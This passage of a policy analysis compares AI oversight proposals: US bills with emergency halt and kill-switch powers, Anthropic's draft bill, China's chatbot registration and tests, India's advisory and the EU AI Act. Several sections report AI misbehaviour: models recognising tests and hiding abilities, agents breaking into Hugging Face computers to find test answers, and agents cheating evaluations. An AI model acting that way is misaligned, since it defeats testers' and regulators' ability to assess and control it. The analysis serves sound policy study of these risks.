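The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that requires only that the risk exist now, even if the disaster could be years away. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly. A drafter who wants an emergency power should specify how soon the harm must be likely, and one who wants a general power to recall models should drop "imminent".

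The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without any technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but could also choose the hearing officer. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

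A court could review a provisional order only after a final order had followed, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could lose a model for 45 days, two and a half times as long as Anthropic lost Fable 5, before a judge looked at the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would review the evidence at all. The bill partly guards against abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts and by requiring a report to Congress within three days. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

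An order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. This would stop a company from evading the order by renaming a model or copying its abilities into a new one. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the emergency order as the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An action like the June directive would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. An administration could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control, or by giving no reason, as Lutnick did.

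### The AI Kill Switch Act and harm that has already happened

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026) on the same day. The bill would require covered companies to be able to cut off users, stop a system or shut it down entirely. A company is covered if it offers others a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, and if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

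If "it" means one particular model, the law would not at first cover a new model, because that model would have no sales from the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and could close this gap then.

The Secretary, acting through the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, could order a slowdown or shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the power would cover any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the Secretary could not act on a forecast of harm. Covered incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage from conduct that nobody intended. They also include interference with a shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and a system pursuing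 a goal its developer or operator did not intend. These last three need not have hurt anyone, so the Secretary could sometimes act on warning signs.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer in five days, the request would be denied, and the company would have 60 days from the date of the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would have no expiry date, and Homeland Security would not have to prove its case again to keep it in force. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to make the case again every 90 days.

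The bill fits the Hugging Face breach poorly. A covered incident must happen outside red-teaming "or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents entered someone else's computers, but it would still have to explain how a model with no customers met the revenue test. The sponsors' copy is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so they probably wrote it without the breach in mind. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use and require a report within 72 hours of a loss of control. The Secretary of Commerce would then have had to argue that the same model could cause far greater damage than it did at Hugging Face.

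A shutdown would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that rely on one model. The bill partly addresses it by requiring Homeland Security, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and graduated steps such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

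### Anthropic's draft and the judge

Politico reported on Anthropic's draft on 16 October. Its danger threshold uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act's, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The list does not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal body or official could do so. Business Today adds that developers would have to protect whistleblowers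 and report critical safety incidents to the department.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He is right that it is weaker. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can be taken offline the same day and the case argued afterwards, whereas under the draft the model stays in use while the department prepares its case and the judge considers it. The draft also covers fewer kinds of weapon, and it registers evaluators, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them and revoke the licence of one whose methods had failed.

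Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the June directive. A judge would make the government show evidence before it did the damage, and an administration would find it harder to punish a company it disliked. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when lawyers are ready, so the delay might be short. But the government would find it hardest to prepare in the cases that matter most, when the model is new and the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

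### Who loses when nobody knows

| Proposal | Who decides | What someone must show | Time limits | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's framework | Congress or a new authority for charters; federal officials for high-risk systems | The developer must show safety | Charter lasts ten years | None described |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New department | Developers need approval to deploy, once rules exist | No end date given for the pause | None described |
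| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary must show imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing, then a court after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred | No expiry | Petition within 48 hours, then an appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | The Commerce Department must show imminent risk | None reported | The judge hears the case before any halt |

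Suppose a developer finishes a model that behaves well in every test, but its testers suspect, and cannot prove, that the model recognises the tests and hides some of its abilities. Under Jayapal's framework, the developer has not demonstrated safety and could not release the model if it counts as high-risk. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the developer could not have built the model during the pause, and afterwards would have to satisfy the department's reviewers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could perhaps justify a provisional order on the suspicion, but would need a written factual basis to keep the model off the market after 45 days. The Kill Switch Act would not apply, because concealment during a structured test is not a covered incident. A judge asked to act under Anthropic's draft would probably refuse.

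The legal default also affects what evidence exists. A developer that must prove its model safe will pay for tests, though it will prefer ones it expects to pass, while a developer that can lose its model only if someone proves danger has a reason not to look for it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about rules triggered by dangerous behaviour. A power to halt therefore needs duties to disclose alongside it. The FRONTIER Act requires many disclosures, including incident reports, outside audits, assessments on demand and summaries of internal risks about every three months. But officials can still act only on what the company has noticed, and according to Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face breach.

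Supporters of prior permission argue that AI should be treated like other regulated industries. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission who endorsed Jayapal's framework, noted that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must meet public terms before doing business. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that most AI work is harmless and should not have to wait for approval. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for covering "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His argument defends the bill's narrow coverage better than its default of letting work proceed without a permit, since a permit rule could cover the same companies.

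The stronger argument against requiring permission is the cost of delay. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in about $82 million in 60 days, the time the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill gave its judges. If a 60-day review caught every model that would otherwise do $1 billion of damage, the delay would be worth its cost only if at least one model in about twelve were that dangerous. For a $100 billion disaster, one in about 1,200 would be enough. Revenue is a crude measure of the cost of delay, and no review catches everything, but the calculation explains why people who worry about the loss of human control favour permission, while those who worry about a bad cyberattack are usually content with a power to halt.

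A late halt order can still shut off a paid service, but not published weights or a model that has escaped from a laboratory. A bill could therefore require advance approval only for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model, and rely on emergency orders for the rest.

### Where the proposals stood at the end of November

None of the three bills had become law. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wanted a vote before this Congress ends in January. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

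LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section outline of a revision that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not published the revised text by 26 November, and Broadband Breakfast asked whether Obernolte would continue to support it.

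Sanders and Casar had hoped their bill would become a priority if Democrats won Congress, which they did in November. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Khanna's bill was still only a plan in mid-November, and Jayapal's framework had no bill text. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, had published his own framework, which would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

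Other Senate proposals were milder. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, outlined a SAFE AI Act under which NIST would lead the testing and verification of models. Talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on a bipartisan bill stalled in September. Cantwell's October framework called for audits before release.

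## Approval and notification rules outside the United States: China, India and the European Union

Chinese officials were testing chatbots and holding back those whose answers they disliked while Congress was still debating its first law on frontier models. India told platforms in March 2024 to get permission for unreliable models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. The European Union makes developers report very large models but lets them continue without waiting for an answer.

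### How a chatbot gets onto China's register

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains no general licence requirement. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers most public chatbots and image generators. The filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file, so on paper this is a notification requirement.

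The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has built a much stricter procedure beside that one. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructs it from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.) A public service goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
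2. It tests its own model and prepares a second, larger filing. The attachments include a security self-assessment report, the service agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials, or outside agencies working for them, can question the model before launch.
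4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The CAC accepts the filing and adds the service to a public list.

The lawyers contradicted one another on some details, such as whether provincial officials run tests themselves or only forward the papers to Beijing, and the procedure was changing from month to month. But the double filing has lasted, and *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, still describes it (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

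Scholars disagree about whether to call this licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers say many companies now only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise supports Sheehan's view with evidence that officials see a model before the public does and can keep it offline. The American registry that Hadfield and her co-authors proposed could also let officials block a model by delaying its registration.

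Nobody outside the CAC knows how often it rejects models, because it publishes only successful filings. A company that falls short can revise its model and reapply as many times as it likes. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch them.

### What the tests look for

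A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out the tests. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks. The first eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity, harming the country's image and spreading pornography or false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

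| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Model refuses forbidden questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Model answers permitted questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A company cannot pass the third test by blocking whole subjects, because the permitted questions cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The company must update its question banks every month and its list of at least 10,000 keywords every week. It must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".

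Meeting these marks took one Hangzhou AI company months of trial and error, according to an employee quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site. The Decoder also reports that a Fudan University laboratory gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, against 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. ByteDance is reportedly among the leaders in safety compliance, so either the laboratory's questions were harder than the official ones or models comply less often in use than a 90% pass mark suggests.

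The standard is formally a recommendation. CSET doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely, and made a similar point in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025). A company that wants the CAC to accept its filing still has a strong reason to follow the parts that officials can check by prompting the model.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking ability or loss of human control. Some dangerous answers would fall under terrorism or violence, but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the tests put the regime's political security first.

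### How long it takes and how many services have passed

Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that its average filing time had fallen to two months after it began giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is about as long as the 60 days that the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill allowed its judges. The two-month average probably leaves out the months a company spends preparing.

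China's national register of generative AI held 64 services at the end of 2023, 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A further 955 apps and features that call a registered model had completed a lighter registration with local offices. Every app must show which registered model or service it uses.

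China's register has grown by about 50 services a month over the ten months since January, or some 600 a year. An American regulator approving frontier models might decide 20 to 40 cases a year. However, most of the Chinese cases are far from the frontier. The register counts services, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Of 201 models in one count for Beijing, 109 were fine-tuned versions of models already on the register, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*.

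Registration alone also does not keep unlawful products off the market. By July 2026, a CAC campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). In the same month, according to the digest, rules on companion chatbots came into force and the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law. The register also includes services that run on phones. The CAC announced seven of these in July and added three more in September and October, along with one service that imitates human interaction.

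### Training a model in China

A Chinese developer does not need the CAC's approval to train a model. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer planning a public service must use lawful training data and explain its sources if inspectors ask, but officials check the data when the developer files or afterwards. A model built only for research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, would not have gone through registration.

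Under trial rules in force since December 2023, Chinese institutions must submit ethically sensitive research, including some AI work, to an ethics committee before it starts. Outside experts must then conduct a second review of a short list of projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people could get hurt. China has since issued measures specifically for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes them as turning ethics review into a service that companies can buy.

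On paper, this is closer to experiment-level review than registration is, because a committee reviews individual projects before work begins. But the committee usually belongs to the institution doing the work, so, like a developer's own safety team, it is not an outside reviewer.

According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who is also listed among the drafters of the testing standard, has said that the rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

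### India's two weeks of permission

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms. They needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model to Indian users, as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and warn users through a pop-up.

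The advisory had a political trigger. India was about to hold a national election, and Google's Gemini had just given a journalist an unwelcome answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024). Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) reports that the advisory also told platforms to prevent bias.

The advisory was barely workable as a permission rule. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could cover all of them, including ones already in use. The advisory set no test for models to pass and no deadline for an answer. Startup founders objected at once. IPRMENTLAW (2024) reported that Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". A junior minister replied within days that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and not at startups, which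 the text had not made clear.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. Platforms no longer needed permission but still had to label unreliable models, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. Indian law firms explain the change differently. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that industry concerns caused it, while JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* points to ambiguities in the first text. Both are probably right, since much of the industry's concern was about the ambiguity.

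India's later measures were also lighter. In guidelines of November 2025, the government saw no need for a separate AI law for the time being, and the rules it issued in February 2026 dealt with labelling synthetic media and removing it quickly.

The episode provides little evidence about whether officials can judge if a model is dangerous, because they had no time to judge one in two weeks. The text's faults still show that a permission rule needs a threshold that a company can check for itself, a named office that takes applications, and a transition period for models already on sale.

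### Notice without approval in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers book computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training ends whether a model will cross it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they should estimate the total before a large run begins.

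The notice can therefore come before training, as in Romney's original framework, but the developer only has to notify the Commission. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays under the stricter duties, but the developer does not have to stop work. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody reported it.

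The stricter duties are to test the model, including by red-teaming, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, gives more detail. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. By the time they put a model on the market, signatories are to send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's remaining risks are acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, except that a company can release its model without the office accepting the report.

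These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and information from the developer
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code
- require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
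- require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The last two powers together come close to the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act, and the Commission does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. But the withdrawal power only covers models on the market. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, yet under its preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Whether those duties apply to a powerful model that a company only uses internally is therefore open to dispute. Even if they did, an order to withdraw the model from the market would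 not stop the company from using it.

### Whether these lessons carry over to catastrophic risk

China shows that a regulator can get access to models from hundreds of companies before launch and make the companies change models that fail. It also shows that a regulator can limit its workload by giving only a light check to products built on a model that has already passed. China's experience of judging models is much less useful for assessing catastrophic risk.

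China's main test measures a model's average behaviour, and a model passes even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain forbidden material. That rate may be tolerable for insults or false rumours, but it is far too high for instructions on making a pathogen, because one complete answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm. A model that gave such instructions in one of every thousand attempts on average would pass easily, and a random sample of 1,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of containing none.

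The tests also measure how a model answers with its safeguards in place, whereas CAISI often tests versions with reduced safeguards. The difference matters most for models with published weights, because users can remove their refusals. Several leading Chinese developers release such models.

The two months that Beijing takes to process a filing are a poor guide to how long a catastrophic-risk review would take. Officials can tell whether an answer is politically forbidden by reading it, but they need specialists, and perhaps laboratory work, to decide whether a model gives real help with a weapon.

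The growth of China's register is also weak evidence about how much the rules burden companies. Companies kept launching products, but the register doesn't record how many they delayed or abandoned. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait, or focus on business customers, where the requirements are lighter.

In both China and India, officials used permission requirements to control what chatbots say about politics. An American drafter who wants a regulator to consider only catastrophic risk should list the grounds for refusal in the statute, as Romney's bill did, and bar the regulator from adding others.

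## Judging whether a reviewer could do the job: evidence, staff, capture and free speech

An American licensing office would have to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, usually before anything had gone wrong. Critics of pre-approval doubt that anyone can make that judgement reliably. They also expect the government to hire too few reviewers, large companies to use the process to their advantage, and courts to strike it down as censorship.

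### What drug approval depends on

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what a veto like the FDA's needs in order to work. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the agency. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Because officials can refuse a drug, they can insist on good trials, and companies run more trials than they otherwise would because officials are harder to satisfy than their own managers.

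The FDA's system rests on conditions that took decades to develop. Frontier AI meets some of them.

| What the regulator needs | New drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A product that stays the same | One molecule | Fine-tuning and new software around the model can change its risks |
| Known developers | Each drug has a sponsor who files for it | A handful of firms, as long as frontier training stays expensive |
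| Visible development | Hard to sell a drug that doctors and insurers do not recognise | Large runs need large data centres, which officials could find |
| Visible tests | Hospitals and outside statisticians take part in trials | Developers do most testing privately and record it inconsistently |
| Known harms | Established ways to measure damage to the liver or heart | Some harms that nobody has yet seen or imagined |

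Carpenter and Ezell worry most about harms that nobody can measure. They compare red-teaming with regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for disasters they have already thought of. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake, in which an official imagines the end of the world and refuses everything.

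An abandoned drug poses little danger on a laboratory shelf, but a thief can run an abandoned model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some training runs should need approval too.

One advantage of AI testing over drug trials is that each attempt is quick and cheap. A drug company may need years to enrol 3,000 patients, while a tester can run 3,000 short attempts on a model in an afternoon. If none of them produces the dangerous result, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. (This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean attempts.) Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million clean attempts, which is expensive but possible. The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble what real users, or the model itself, will later do.

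### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a drug acts on the liver in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Carpenter and Ezell mentioned this concern about advanced models in 2024. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well leading models recognise tests, using transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people.

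Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, it behaved worse in some cases. Repeating that experiment requires the model's weights, so a reviewer who can only send the model questions over the internet cannot do it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department demand the weights, but most other schemes would not give reviewers that power.

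Tests of agents, which take many steps on their own, also produce misleading scores. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to their test. NIST's page for CAISI lists a research post on agents that cheat in evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied these evaluations, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made on the way. He said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

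Checking every step takes a lot of work. The Washington think tank IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Evaluators also have to test the model with different supporting software, since a poor setup can hide what it is able to do.

A positive result is therefore much better evidence than a negative one. If a model writes a working attack during a test, it has that ability whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the tester may have prompted it badly. Test results alone can justify refusing a model, but they are not enough to approve one safely. A law that puts the burden of proof on the developer therefore needs other evidence that the developer can supply, which could include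 how well it isolates and monitors the model, whether it can withdraw the model, and what staff found when they looked for signs of test recognition.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. The FDA started without a veto over most medicines. A 1906 law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, but did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. Officials and scientists learned to run good trials along the way. On this view, compulsory testing and incident reports for AI could build the expertise needed for licensing.

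Disasters pushed the changes through. Congress required safety review in 1938, the year after a liquid antibiotic killed about a hundred Americans. A regulator can learn from accidents only if they are small enough to survive, and the paper accepts that the most severe AI risks may call for strict rules from the start. The paper also gives a reason not to approve a product on the promise of later study. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had made 85 commitments to do further research, and five years later they had fulfilled 26.

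### Thirty people and forty evaluations

CAISI is the obvious place to build a reviewing office. This autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff of about 30 had completed 40-odd evaluations by May. If most of those came after its first agreements with developers in August 2024, it did about two a month, or 24 a year, which is close to the low end of the 20 to 40 releases a year that a model-approval law might cover.

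However, evaluating a model is much less work than deciding whether to license it. CAISI gives feedback to the developer, and nobody can appeal. A licensing office would also have to write reasons for its decisions that could hold up in court, check that the developer had disclosed everything, and inspect companies between applications.

Congress has kept CAISI's budget small, giving it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the total nearer $15 million because it counts a loan from a government technology fund. The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the $10 million figure according to the Associated Press, and almost six times the $15 million figure according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*,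 which implies a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety reports on their summer models list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its present job and $84 million to do a full one. Running evaluations and monitoring new models alone would cost $13.7 million, which is more than CAISI's entire budget from Congress. These estimates cover the tasks in President Trump's AI Action Plan, which do not include licensing.

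The drug and nuclear regulators work on a very different scale. The figures for them below are approximate and reflect recent years.

| | CAISI | FDA's drug centre | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | About 5,000 | Between 2,500 and 3,000 |
| Work | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | About 50 wholly new drugs a year, hundreds of generics, and changes to existing drugs | Oversight of more than 90 operating reactors, and occasional applications for new ones |
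| Decision time | No formal decision | Target of 6 or 10 months, after a two-month check of the application | Almost four years for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, approved in 2012 |
| Main source of money | Taxpayers | Company fees for much of drug review, more than $4 million for a typical new-drug application | Fees from the nuclear industry |

Reviewing 40 models would take far fewer than 5,000 people. Under a 90-day limit, officials would have five to ten reviews open at any time, by the earlier estimate. If each review needed a team of ten, that would mean 50 to 100 reviewers, costing $18 million to $35 million a year at IFP's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee. Computing power, lawyers, inspectors and secure buildings might double or triple that. The total would still be close to the $100 million that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually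 need, although his own bill to write the centre into law provides $20 million.

Fees could cover this. If developers shared a $100 million budget across 20 to 40 reviews, the fee per review would be $2.5 million to $5 million, about what a drug company pays the FDA. For a company that spends $1 billion on AI, one review would add at most 0.5% to that spending.

Hiring would be a harder problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty", but a reviewer who expects to return to a developer within two years may be reluctant to refuse its application. The government could also buy some of the tests. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks. It was the company's first benchmark through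 a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Review time is a bigger difference. Many models would no longer be at the frontier after a ten-month review, so AI bills allow 60 or 90 days. Short deadlines are also risky. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although agency staff disputed the data.

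Regulators with no effective deadline tend to be too slow to approve. The public blames an official who approves a dangerous product, but few people notice the benefits lost when a good one is delayed. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have made this complaint for decades, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. AI models pose a further difficulty because, unlike a reactor's design, they can change while officials study them.

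### Who gains from a licence

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would each reduce the harm it is meant to reduce, and whether each would conflict with other things the public wants, such as competition or privacy. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, supports some government oversight, having also proposed the national registry with Hadfield.

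Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary for policymakers, raises some practical doubts about licensing. It estimates that setting up an agency, deciding who needs a licence and writing test standards would take months if not years. It also warns that licensing could burden developers with little money most, discourage useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. It prefers audits with proper oversight and reports of harmful incidents to licensing.

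The brief acknowledges that many of these problems also affect registration, disclosure and audits, so they do not by themselves show that licensing is the wrong choice. Private audits have the added weakness that companies can choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by such evaluators.

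Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, made a more direct case against licensing in June 2023. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* treats licences as a non-proliferation measure, like controls on nuclear weapons, and argues that they would help only the incumbents. Kapoor and Narayanan think the government could not stop determined developers, and they warn that if everyone depends on a few approved models, one security flaw could affect everyone at once.

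The claims that licensing would be unenforceable and that it would stifle competition are in tension, but both could be true if small, law-abiding companies gave up while lawbreakers carried on. This is plausible for models slightly behind the frontier, which many groups can afford to copy. It is much less plausible at the frontier, because a very large training run needs a data centre full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that officials could detect such runs through companies that rent out computing power, much as Romney's framework proposed. A licence could therefore delay the spread of an ability but probably not stop it for good.

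Supporters of licensing say a high threshold would keep it from harming competition. A rule limited to companies that spend $1 billion on AI would cover the five to ten US firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted. A $5 million application is half a percent of such a company's spending, but it would take a quarter of the money of a startup with $20 million. A high threshold therefore answers the fear that licences would crush startups, as long as it is adjusted as computing gets cheaper. This argument does not work for ControlAI's much lower threshold for data centres.

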